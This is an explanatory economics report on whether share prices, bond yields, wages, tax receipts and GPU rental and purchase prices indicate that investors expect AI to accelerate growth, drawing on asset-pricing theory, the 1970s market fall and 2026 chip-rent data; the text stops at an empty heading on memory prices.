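# Market prices, wages and tax revenues as signs that investors expect AI to speed up growth

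## How a price can reveal what investors expect

Market prices, wages and tax revenues can be indirect evidence of whether investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up economic growth. Official statistics record growth only after it has happened, but what investors pay for a share or bond today depends partly on the returns they expect years ahead. If enough of them came to expect a burst of growth, some prices ought to move well before the statistics did.

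### What "expected acceleration" means

Expected acceleration is investors' belief that AI will raise economic growth well above its long-run trend, whether or not it does. How far above is partly a matter of convention. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set a very high threshold, which is AI that pushes growth in world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. A rise from 2% to 5% would fall far short of that, but the economy would still double in 14 years instead of 35.

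AI can be useful without permanently raising growth. Suppose it lets firms produce 5% more with the same workers and machines, and the gain takes ten years to spread. Growth is about half a percentage point higher for that decade, then returns to its earlier rate. AI can also be very profitable without much growth, for instance if an AI company earns its money by taking customers from older firms. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) distinguishes the belief that AI can transform the economy from the belief that it offers profit opportunities that may never bring widespread prosperity. A high share price for an AI company could reflect either belief.

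Economic statistics showed no clear acceleration in growth by mid-2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 measures, most of which record what the economy has already done. In its July 2026 update, the lab rated six measures as neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The last two were the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research, and both were continuing a long upward trend.

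### What a future payment is worth today

A share entitles its owner to a stream of future payments. The present value of that stream is what it is worth today. It is less than the plain sum, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime and because future payments are uncertain. If an asset should pay C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, its present value is

P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

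Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. At a rate of 5%, a payment of 100 due in ten years is worth about 61 today. At 8%, it is worth about 46.

When payments grow forever at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to P = C₁/(r − g), which economists call the Gordon model. An asset that will pay 5 next year, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, is worth 5/0.05, or 100. If investors come to expect growth of 5% and the discount rate stays the same, the price rises to about 167. But faster growth across the whole economy should also raise interest rates, and if the discount rate rises to 10%, the price is 100 again. Chow and his co-authors therefore regard share prices as an ambiguous guide to whether investors expect growth to speed up, because larger future profits raise prices, a higher discount rate lowers them, and theory alone does not settle which effect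 is bigger.

### How scattered information gets into a price

No single investor knows much about the future of AI. An engineer may know that a new chip works, and a purchasing manager may know that her company has doubled its order for servers. The efficient market hypothesis holds that trading collects this scattered knowledge into prices. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2013) explains that anyone who could foresee a large rise in a share over the coming year would buy it at once, which would raise the price until the share was no longer a bargain. After that, the price moves only in response to news, which nobody can predict.

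In a famous case, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, wanted to know which metal the designers of the early hydrogen bomb were using as fuel. The engineers would not tell him, so he followed the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals and saw one, Lithium Corp. of America, rise much more than the rest. His memorandum correctly named lithium, and RAND suppressed it. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the lost study from old newspaper prices. Lithium Corp.'s shares gained 48% within three weeks of the successful test on 1 March 1954 and returned 461% over the whole year.

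Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, re-ran the test on the later months of 1953, when Alchian says he was watching. The result held, but it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level with a slightly shorter comparison period. Another possible explanation is that some buyers had heard about the company's growing revenue, since that November it reported revenue per share eight times that of the year before.

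The hypothesis has well-known limits. The economist Robert Shiller found in 1981 that share prices swing far more than later dividends can justify. Investors who notice a mistaken price may lack the credit to bet against it on a large enough scale. Gathering information also costs money, and nobody would profit from doing so if prices already reflected all of it, so prices must leave some of it out. Market efficiency is also hard to measure, because any test needs a model of what a normal return would be. A failed test may therefore mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong, as *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell 2014) explains and as Eugene Fama, the hypothesis's best-known proponent, recognized himself.

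Expected acceleration adds a further difficulty, because investors would have to price something they have never seen. Some evidence suggests they can. Finer's *No Shock Waves through Wall Street?* found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, returns were lower for firms headquartered in places that experts and the public thought more exposed to nuclear attack. But that danger was immediate and widely reported, and a contested change that may take decades is probably harder to price. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued that low long-term interest rates were evidence against advanced AI arriving soon, they had to leave open the possibility that markets were badly wrong.

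### Why compare two prices

A company's share price reflects everything that affects the company, including inflation, interest rates and the general mood. A relative price, the price of one thing divided by the price of another, removes influences common to both. If a chipmaker's shares rise by 30% while the whole market rises by 30%, the cause probably has little to do with chips. If they rise by 30% while the shares of software firms fall by 10%, the relative price has risen by 44%, and the cause must be something that affected the two industries differently. Alchian could draw his inference from the rise in Lithium Corp.'s shares because the shares of beryllium, thorium and thallium producers had not risen with them.

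There is also some evidence that investors are better at comparing companies than at valuing the market as a whole, as the economist Paul Samuelson believed. Jung and Shiller (2002) tested this view in *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market*, using the 49 US firms with unbroken share records from 1926 to 2001. If investors price shares sensibly, a firm whose shares are expensive relative to its dividend should later raise that dividend faster. Over ten-year spans, this pattern held for 42 of the 49 firms, but it reversed when Jung and Shiller combined them into one portfolio. The contrast is large, though the sample is small and unusual because it includes only firms that survived the whole period.

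Relative prices also help if some investors fear that AI will kill everyone, or hope that it will make everyone so rich that money stops mattering. In either case a share would be worthless to its owner, so a growing belief in such outcomes would lower the prices of all long-dated assets. Andrews and Farboodi show that this doesn't change the ratio of two assets' prices, provided both pay out at the same date. For example, if two shares are worth 100 and 50, a new 10% chance that all payouts become worthless cuts them to 90 and 45, and the ratio is still two.

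The condition about dates matters because interest rates alone can change the relative price of two companies when one company's profits come much later than the other's. If the discount rate rises from 5% to 6%, a payment due in five years loses about 5% of its value, and one due in twenty years loses about 17%.

### Probability, size and timing

Even a clean price is a single number, and several beliefs can produce it. Imagine a chipmaker whose shares would be worth 100 if there were no AI boom and 500 if there were one. They trade at 140. Leaving risk and interest aside, the price should be the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities:

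140 = (1 − p) × 100 + p × 500

This gives p = 0.1, a 10% chance of the boom. If investors have in mind a smaller boom that would take the shares only to 200, the same price of 140 implies a 40% chance. The price determines only the probability multiplied by the gain, which is 40 in both cases, so it can't show which boom investors have in mind. A 10% chance of an enormous boom might count as expecting faster economic growth, but a 40% chance of a good decade for chipmakers would not.

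The price also depends on when investors expect the boom to arrive. At a discount rate of 8%, money due in nine years is worth half as much as money today, so a 20% chance of the large boom also supports a price of 140 if its extra 400 arrives only after nine years. If news then convinces investors that the same boom, with the same 20% chance, is about to begin, the price rises to 180. An outsider who saw only the move from 140 to 180 could just as well conclude that the chance of an immediate boom had doubled from 10% to 20%.

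### What aversion to risk changes

Unlike in the simplified case so far, real investors value an extra dollar differently depending on whether the boom comes. Campbell sets out the standard theory, in which the price of a claim that pays one dollar in a particular future depends on the probability of that future multiplied by how much an extra dollar would matter to the investor in that future. Economists call the weights inferred from market prices "risk-neutral probabilities", and the 10% in the chipmaker example is one of these.

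Beliefs can lie on either side of it. Suppose a boom would make investors rich, so that an extra dollar then would matter only half as much to them as it would without a boom. They will pay little for an asset that does well just when they need it least, and a price of 140 then implies that they put the chance of the boom at about 18%. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026)

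 gives a reason to take this case seriously: the profits of AI firms may depend heavily on the investment cycle, energy prices and hopes for productivity across the economy, and investors demand extra return for risks of that kind.

If a boom would cost many investors their jobs, an extra dollar would matter more to them in the boom. If it mattered, say, twice as much, the same price of 140 would imply only about a 5% chance of a boom. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that a similar effect already pushes the price of AI shares above what expected profits alone would justify. In its account, founders and early backers hold much of the equity in AI, so other people buy the AI shares they can get as partial insurance against being displaced.

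### Lasting assets and current services

How quickly a price responds to a change in expectations depends on what the buyer gets. A share, a bond or a machine earns its owner income for years, so news about 2030 can change its price today. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduces a study of companies that announced higher dividends, in which share prices jumped at the announcement and then moved in no clear direction. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A credible demonstration that AI agents can modernise old software should lead investors to revise their forecasts for different firms by different amounts, long before any of them reports a change in earnings.

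Buyers use up an hour of computing or a month of an engineer's work right away, so they pay for what it is worth now. The value of a chip also depends on the rent it will earn in later years. At a discount rate of 10%, a chip that rents for $10,000 a year and will last four years is worth about $31,700. If investors learn today that rents will double from the third year on, the chip's value rises by 45% to about $46,000, while this year's rent is not directly affected. Firms that expect a boom may still rent computing and hire engineers now to prepare for it, which raises current demand. But payments for current services mostly follow current demand, so they reflect expectations only indirectly.

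People were proposing signals of this kind well before ChatGPT. Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, demand for the computer hardware it runs on should climb as well. He doubted that this was near, and offered 20-to-1 odds that computers and electronics, 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, would not pass 5% by 2025. Today there are five main candidates:

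- the prices of computing hardware, both to buy and to rent;
- the shares of chipmakers relative to those of software firms;
- pay for people with AI skills;
- tax revenues, which rise with wages, profits and gains on shares;
- long-term interest rates, which depend on how much people want to save and borrow.

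## Which prices should move first

If investors learned today that AI would speed up economic growth from the mid-2030s, market prices, wages and tax revenues would react at different times, depending on how much of the future each covers and how slowly supply can respond. A share price covers decades of dividends, while an hourly wage covers only an hour of work. Where producers can expand quickly, they would meet extra demand with extra output, so prices would hardly rise.

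### From share prices to national statistics

Shares and long-term bonds should move first. In the earlier example of a share worth 100, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, about 62 of the 100 comes from dividends more than ten years away. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses a quarter of its price if the yield investors require rises from 3% to 4%.

Forward prices and bids for scarce inputs should come next. If buyers want a fraction d more of something at every price, its price rises by roughly d/(s + e), where s is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and e is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If demand rises by 30% and e is 0.5, the price rises by 50% when supply barely responds (s = 0.1), but by only 10% when producers can expand easily (s = 2.5).

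The supply of advanced chips, memory chips, building sites with a grid connection and senior AI researchers is slow to expand, because a chip factory or a power line takes years to build and a senior researcher takes years to train. Buyers who expect a shortage in 2029 therefore have reason to sign contracts now, which raises the forward price for 2029 even if chips are plentiful today.

Some buyers commit to purchases years in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had contracted for $518 billion of future spending on computing infrastructure when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). At least $110 billion of that will go to Amazon by April 2036, and at least $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033. The economics site Econofact reports that pay packages for the top AI innovators have grown very rapidly. The spending commitments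 and the pay could both reflect a race for customers rather than an expectation that growth will speed up.

Posted wages should move later and by less. Employers pay mainly for work they need now, many revise pay only once a year, and more people can learn ordinary AI skills within a year or two.

Taxes on share-based pay and capital gains follow share prices with a lag. Suppose a company promises an employee 1,000 shares, worth $100 each, in four equal yearly batches. She owes income tax on each batch when she receives it. If the share price doubles the day after the promise and stays there, her taxable income from the shares is $50,000 a year for four years instead of $25,000. An investor who buys shares owes tax on the gain only after selling them, which may be decades later.

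Corporate taxes depend on profits that firms have already earned, and deductions for new equipment can reduce them at first. Productivity rises only when firms have learned to produce more with the same workers and machines. Capital's share of income rises when profits outgrow wages across the economy. The economist William Nordhaus relied largely on slow measures like these to test whether a burst of growth was approaching.

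The table shows the order, with typical delays for US data.

| Signal | Why it comes at this point | Typical reporting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and long-term bonds | Owners receive payments for decades, so distant news changes the price at once | None |
| Forward prices and bids for scarce inputs | Buyers secure supplies years ahead, and supply grows slowly | Days for traded contracts; up to three months for deals that appear in company accounts; private deals may never appear |
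| Posted wages | Employers pay for current work, and more people can learn the skills | Days for job adverts; one to five weeks for official wage figures |
| Taxes on share-based pay and capital gains | Tax falls due when employees receive shares or investors sell them | One business day for total withholding; up to 15 months for tax on gains |
| Corporate taxes | Companies pay out of profits already earned | Days for total receipts; two to three months for national profit figures |
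| Productivity | Firms must first reorganize their work | Five or six weeks after the quarter ends, then years of revisions |
| Capital's share of income | Profits must outgrow wages across the economy | Two to three months, then years of revisions |

An outsider may see the signals in a slightly different order. Tax withheld on a batch of employees' shares appears in the Treasury's published totals the next business day, mixed with tax on ordinary pay, while a private contract for chips may stay secret. The expected order also applies only to news about the distant future. If AI companies need more chips this month, chip rents can rise before long-term bond prices change.

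### The fall in US shares in the 1970s

The computing revolution is the obvious test, but it began with a fall in share prices. The value of all listed US shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years (Jovanovic 2000, *Technology and the Stock Market*). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell from 19.5 times those companies' earnings in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later. Yet Intel had developed its second microprocessor by late 1972, and affordable personal computers appeared within two years.

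Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argued that good news about computers helped cause the market's fall. On their account, investors concluded from the late 1960s on that the old technologies had lost momentum or would give way to information technology (IT). The firms that would profit from IT added to the market's value only in the 1980s.

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) modeled this in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*. In their model, new capital destroys the value of old capital with a lag, but the price of old capital falls as soon as investors see this coming. In the first version of the paper (2000), they assumed that investors anticipated the IT revolution by early 1973, that existing firms resisted it, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to force many of them to change before the mid-1980s.

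Shares can fall on good news. Suppose all listed firms together are worth 100, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8% as before. Investors then learn of a technology that will make total profits 30% higher from the eleventh year on. But the listed firms are bad at using it, and from then on will earn only half of what they would have earned without it. Firms that nobody has founded yet will earn the rest.

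The first ten years of dividends are still worth 38. The later ones fall in value from 62 to 31, so the listed firms drop from 100 to 69. The present value of everyone's future profits has risen from 100 to 119, but the other 50 belongs to future founders and their backers, and investors can't buy it on an exchange. If the new firms list ten years later, the market will then be worth 175, compared with 134 if the technology had never appeared. But the new firms will account for 108 of the 175, and people who held the old shares throughout will still have lost. If faster growth also raised the discount rate, the initial fall would be larger.

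Several facts fit this account. Microsoft did not list until 1986, and companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996. On average, firms list about 20 years after their main innovation, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Technology May Cause Stock Volatility*. Jovanovic adds that small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982, and that the shares of IT-intensive industries fell most in 1973–74. Households also saved less, which would make sense if they foresaw higher incomes or owned valuable unlisted businesses.

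### Other explanations for the fall

The timing fits the oil crisis at least as well. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and the largest falls in share prices came in the following months. Jovanovic rejects this explanation because oil was a small part of firms' costs and oil-intensive industries did no worse than others. He also argues that an oil shock should hurt current earnings more than later ones, so shares should have fallen by less than GDP. That argument works only if the shock fades, but real energy prices were 2.1 times their 1972 level by 1981 and had still not returned to that level 20 years after the embargo.

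These figures come from Alpanda and Peralta-Alva's *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74* (2007), which confirms that the most energy-intensive industries did not suffer the largest falls. The direct effect of energy bills also seems too small to explain the crash, since the model in Wei's *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* yields a fall of only about 2%.

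Alpanda and Peralta-Alva propose that expensive energy lowered market values indirectly, by leading firms to adopt energy-saving machines and making their old machines obsolete. They found that the industries that later cut their energy costs most had tended to lose more market value in 1973–74, but the correlation was only 0.276, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between industries. They attributed nearly half of the fall in market value to this mechanism in their draft and a third in the published version.

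The most direct test of the IT explanation uses Tobin's q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment. Tobin's q fell by about half in 1973–74 and did not recover until the 1990s. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, built a model in which firms cannot turn old machines back into cash or convert them to the new technology. In such a model, q can fall below one only if firms stop buying old machines. Learning that a better technology will arrive later does not make them stop, so the news has no effect on q.

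In Peralta-Alva's model, the actual arrival of the technology can produce a fall in share values as large as the real one, but only alongside a doubling of investment and a strong economic expansion. The opposite happened in the mid-1970s. When Peralta-Alva added the productivity slowdown that older methods of production suffered, the model matched the wider economy but produced a 20% fall in share values, less than half of the actual drop.

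Peralta-Alva also found little sign that new firms were taking profits from old ones. Industries did not become less concentrated between 1974 and 1984. The old firms' market value started to recover relative to their sales around 1986, and their cash flow tended to rise with that of the new firms or to show no clear relation to it. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Hobijn and Jovanovic's explanation, which requires the old firms to lose out.

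Changes in taxes and regulation are another possible cause of the 1974 collapse. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott estimated that they could explain half of it, but Peralta-Alva reports that another economist's fuller calculation produced an almost imperceptible fall.

The arithmetic of unlisted firms is sound whichever explanation is right, but it probably explains only part of the 1973–74 fall. Its weakest assumption is that investors already understood in 1973 what computers would do.

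### Unlisted AI firms in 2026

Leading AI developers were also missing from the stock market for most of the AI boom. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list, and it closed the day with a market value of about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The listing added more than a trillion dollars to the total value of listed US shares without any investor needing to become more optimistic. A measure such as market value relative to GDP therefore reflects changes in which firms are listed as well as changes in expectations.

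The parallel with the 1970s is incomplete because large listed companies own parts of the unlisted ones. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. It raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion from investors that included Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO* (2026), so anyone who held shares in those companies had an indirect claim on OpenAI's profits. The incumbents' losses were also less widespread this time. Early in 2026, software shares were a third below their recent peak while the S&P 500 was just below its record, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*.

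Unlisted firms can even raise the price of listed AI shares, because investors want those shares as insurance, as *Hedging the Singularity* describes. In its model, with a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is about double that of other shares. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, including a 25% fall in the typical household's consumption if the leap comes. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.

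### An apparent bubble without irrational investors

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) offer a reason why the shares of innovators that have already listed often soar and then crash. In their model, a few firms start using a new technology, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. The rest of the economy learns from the results and adopts the technology only if the expected gain justifies the cost and risk.

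At first, the uncertainty raises the price of the new firms' shares, because growth compounds. A firm with equal chances of growing by 0% or 20% a year for ten years will end up 3.6 times as large on average, compared with 2.6 times for a firm that is certain to grow by 10% a year. Investors also don't demand much extra return for this risk, since the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth.

As large-scale adoption becomes likely, everyone's wealth comes to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer escape the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, and prices fall. The model gives an exact form to this reversal. When there is no chance of adoption, the logarithm of the new firms' market value relative to their capital contains the term

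½ A²σ²

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the productivity gain and A increases with the time over which the gain can accumulate. On adoption, the term becomes

½ A²(1 − 2γ)σ²

where γ is investors' aversion to risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the number in front of A²σ² changes from 0.5 to −3.5. The same uncertainty that raised the price now lowers it, seven times as strongly.

The economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of 50,000 simulated histories. With settings chosen to resemble the internet boom, the new firms' market value in those cases rose fivefold on average and then fell by half. Investors in the model never expect the fall. Across all 50,000 histories they earned exactly the average return they had expected, and the "bubble" appears only when someone looks back and picks out the technologies that were adopted.

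The Nasdaq, an exchange with many technology companies, behaved similarly. Its index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, a larger fall than in the simulation. Its risk also changed as predicted. In 1997, the Nasdaq typically moved 1% when the older exchanges moved 1%, and by mid-2002 it typically moved 2%. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in railroad shares before the Civil War, with prices falling and risk rising around 1857.

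Where productivity comes in the order is less clear. Growth in their measure, which compares output with labor and capital together, was about 1% a year through the 1990s and reached 2.5% in 2004, well after share prices peaked. But output per hour, another measure of productivity, rose together with the Nasdaq. Its growth sped up from about 1.5% a year to 2.5% after 1995, according to figures they quote from Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

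Data from longer periods give more support for a late rise in productivity. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, DeLong (2003) notes that output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then slowed abruptly just as the microprocessor arrived. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that growth was slower in the electricity and IT eras than in the decades just before each. *Is the IT Revolution Over?*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, reports that the price of IT shares relative to their dividends explains nearly half of the variation in later productivity growth. This is a strong result, but it is based on a single technological wave.

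There is also evidence against reading long swings in share prices as forecasts. Boldrin and Peralta-Alva (2009), in *What Happened to the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that the dividends companies actually paid cannot account for the market's long-run trends. All these studies compare share prices with the wider economy, so they do not test the middle of the table, from forward prices to taxes.

AI has revived interest in Pástor and Veronesi's work, which was the subject of a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025 (Fox 2025, *This Is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*). In August 2026, the European Central Bank published a blog post arguing, based on research on past technological revolutions, that share prices would probably fall. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, though, only someone who already knew that AI would be adopted on a large scale could predict such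 a fall. The model also implies that AI shares can drop because investors have become more confident that the whole economy will use AI, so a drop alone is poor evidence that they have stopped expecting faster growth.

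## Prices of computing hardware

A chip can be bought or rented by the hour. Only the purchase price depends directly on what the chip will earn in later years, so comparing it with the rental price can give some indication of what buyers expect the chip to earn.

### Rent and purchase price

The economist Dale Jorgenson worked out the standard connection in the 1960s. Suppose a company buys a chip, rents it out for a year and then sells it. It breaks even if the rent covers the interest on the purchase, the wear on the chip and the fall in the market price of that model:

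yearly rent = chip price × (interest + wear + expected yearly fall in price)

Economists call the yearly cost of owning a chip, made up of interest, wear and the expected fall in its price, the user cost. A chip is worth the price at which this cost equals its yearly rent. If a chip rents for $10,000 a year, interest is 10%, wear is 5% and buyers expect the price to fall by 25% a year, the chip is worth $10,000/0.40, or $25,000. If they expect a fall of 40%, it is worth about $18,200, and if they expect a fall of 5%, it is worth $50,000.

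An expected acceleration in growth could raise or lower the chip price. Faster progress would make existing chips obsolete sooner by bringing better ones, but stronger demand for computing would let owners keep earning money from old chips. The two effects can also cancel out. If better chips alone would cut the price by 40% a year and growing demand adds back 15 percentage points, the price falls by 25% a year and the chip still sells for $25,000.

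For comparison, *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates from past data that the price of a given amount of chip performance has fallen by about 30% a year. A chip whose price followed that trend would sell for about $22,200 in this example.

The table covers four kinds of news. Every row uses the same interest and wear, and the second-to-last row assumes that growing demand slows the yearly fall in price to 5%.

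| News | Rent this year | Chip price | Rent agreed now for next year | Old chips against new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $25,000 | $7,500 | No change |
| Shortage that lasts one year | $20,000 | $34,100 | $7,500 | Old chips gain |
| Demand doubles for good | $20,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | Old chips gain until supply catches up |
| Demand will keep growing | $10,000 | $50,000 | $9,500 | Little change at first |
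| Better chips will arrive sooner | $10,000 | $18,200 | $6,000 | Old chips lose ground |

High chip rents are weak evidence by themselves, because a temporary shortage also raises rents. The evidence is stronger if chip prices rise at least as fast as rents and forward prices rise too. If chip prices rose while rents stayed the same, that would be the clearest sign that expectations had changed. Even that would only be evidence about future demand for chips, which could boom without the whole economy growing much faster.

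### Chip rents since 2023

Most published rental prices are for graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. The H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the newer Blackwell generation. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory.

At an earlier peak, an H100 rented for about $8 an hour, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). One-year contracts were much cheaper, at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Contract prices therefore fell a little over 20% a year, somewhat slower than the 30% trend.

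SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent on a typical one-year H100 contract then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some were subletting their chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise largely to AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than chatbots do.

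GPU rents kept rising for much of the year. The data firm Silicon Data put the H100's rent at just under $2 in January and nearly $3 by August, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Another data firm, Ornn, recorded a high of $2.94 on 25 May, and the price then fell by 3% to 9%.

The first broad decline in rents came in November. Contract rents for B300 chips and for GB300s, which pair them with an Nvidia processor, fell by 10% in a month, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. For many contracts it was the first monthly fall on record. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply at the end of the month.

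SemiAnalysis blamed new supply. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went straight into five-year contracts, so few were left for shorter rentals and those prices were erratic. The Chinese-language report 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) lists three additions to supply:

- More than 600 megawatts of capacity from an Nvidia program, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- Up to 3 gigawatts that SpaceX, which runs large AI data centers, is building partly for short-term customers.
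- About 300 megawatts that overseas customers had to give up under new US export rules.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were still rising significantly for large blocks of chips with fast connections, and were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little. SpaceX sells computing, so he has an interest in the matter, but he also publicly asked to rent GB300s that were already running.

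SpaceX cut what it charges small customers for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) quotes analysts at New Street Research, who see the cut as bringing those customers closer to the prices Anthropic and Google already pay, not as a collapse.

Other late readings were mixed. In the week to 28 November, rent for the B300 fell by 5.7% to $10.85, but rent for the B200 rose by 4.7% to $9.52 and rents for the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One month of falling rents after a burst of new supply looks like a shortage easing, and is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind about AI.

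### Why the indexes disagree

SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all publish H100 rents, but they collect different prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about contracts of a set length, reports the range of the middle half of the answers, and checks it against actual deals, a few of which it arranges itself. It also publishes an hourly composite index, which averages prices from many clouds and gives more weight to the hyperscalers. The index excludes implausible jumps and, for the H100, blends in the survey.

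Silicon Data (2025) launched its daily H100 index with 3.5 million prices from various rental platforms, adjusted for differences in how sellers configure the chips. Ornn uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

One reason for the disagreement is that asking prices differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices vary even more by type of seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), which checked price pages in September 2026, found H100s at $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and about $7 from Microsoft and Amazon. An index that gives more weight to hyperscalers such as these two will be higher for that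 reason alone.

Price trends also differ by contract length. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40%, while SemiAnalysis's composite price fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Cloud providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods and let the share of chips in use vary. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out, so nobody could rent one at the posted price.

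SemiAnalysis concludes that posted prices often lag behind contract prices, while the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. Both could be right, because Tunguz uses Ornn's transaction prices, which respond to a shortage sooner than posted prices do.

None of these indexes covers the largest deals well. Semafor notes that neither Silicon Data nor Ornn has access to the private contracts of companies such as Google and Meta, so they rely on smaller clouds, whose prices fluctuate more. Anthropic alone has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing through 2029, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

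### Old chips against new ones

Rents for Hopper chips rose in 2026, though until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to drop considerably as Blackwell chips, which do the same work much more cheaply, became common. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 2026 comparison by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that Ornn's rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Rents for the six-year-old A100 had also risen. Rents for the models the firm tracked were 9% to 143% above what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

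*Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Meta has a stake in that view because in January 2025 it lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its reported depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion.

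The shortage is the simplest explanation. Customers who cannot get a B300 will take an H100, and AI companies have been renewing their H100 contracts, which keeps those chips off the market. Some renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a more lasting reason for older chips to keep their value. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can do a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model, and many run well on older hardware. Ornn sells data and brokerage to chip owners, so it benefits if the chips keep their value. But the argument is plausible, and if it is right, old chips will stay useful after the shortage ends.

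If chips are becoming obsolete faster, the gap between rents for old and new chips should still widen, and Tunguz found that it did in the spring. Ornn's B200 rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, and the gap between B200 and H200 rents reached $1.80, up from a low of $0.28 the previous November. Tunguz reads this as a sign that old chips are losing value. But an H200 then rented for about $3.15, more than a B200 had in March, so the H200 had lost value only relative to the B200.

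The later figures are inconclusive. If the H200's rental price rose by 160% and the B200's by 120%, the B200's percentage premium over the H200 shrank over the year. Its premium over the H100, whose price rose by only 35%, grew by more than half. The H100 and H200 differ mainly in memory, so renters may have been paying for memory capacity rather than newness.

Silicon Data's figures suggest the opposite for the H100, with the B200 renting for roughly 2.5 times as much in January and 1.9 times as much in August. Whether Blackwell rents rose relative to the H100's in 2026 therefore depends on the index used.

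### Memory prices

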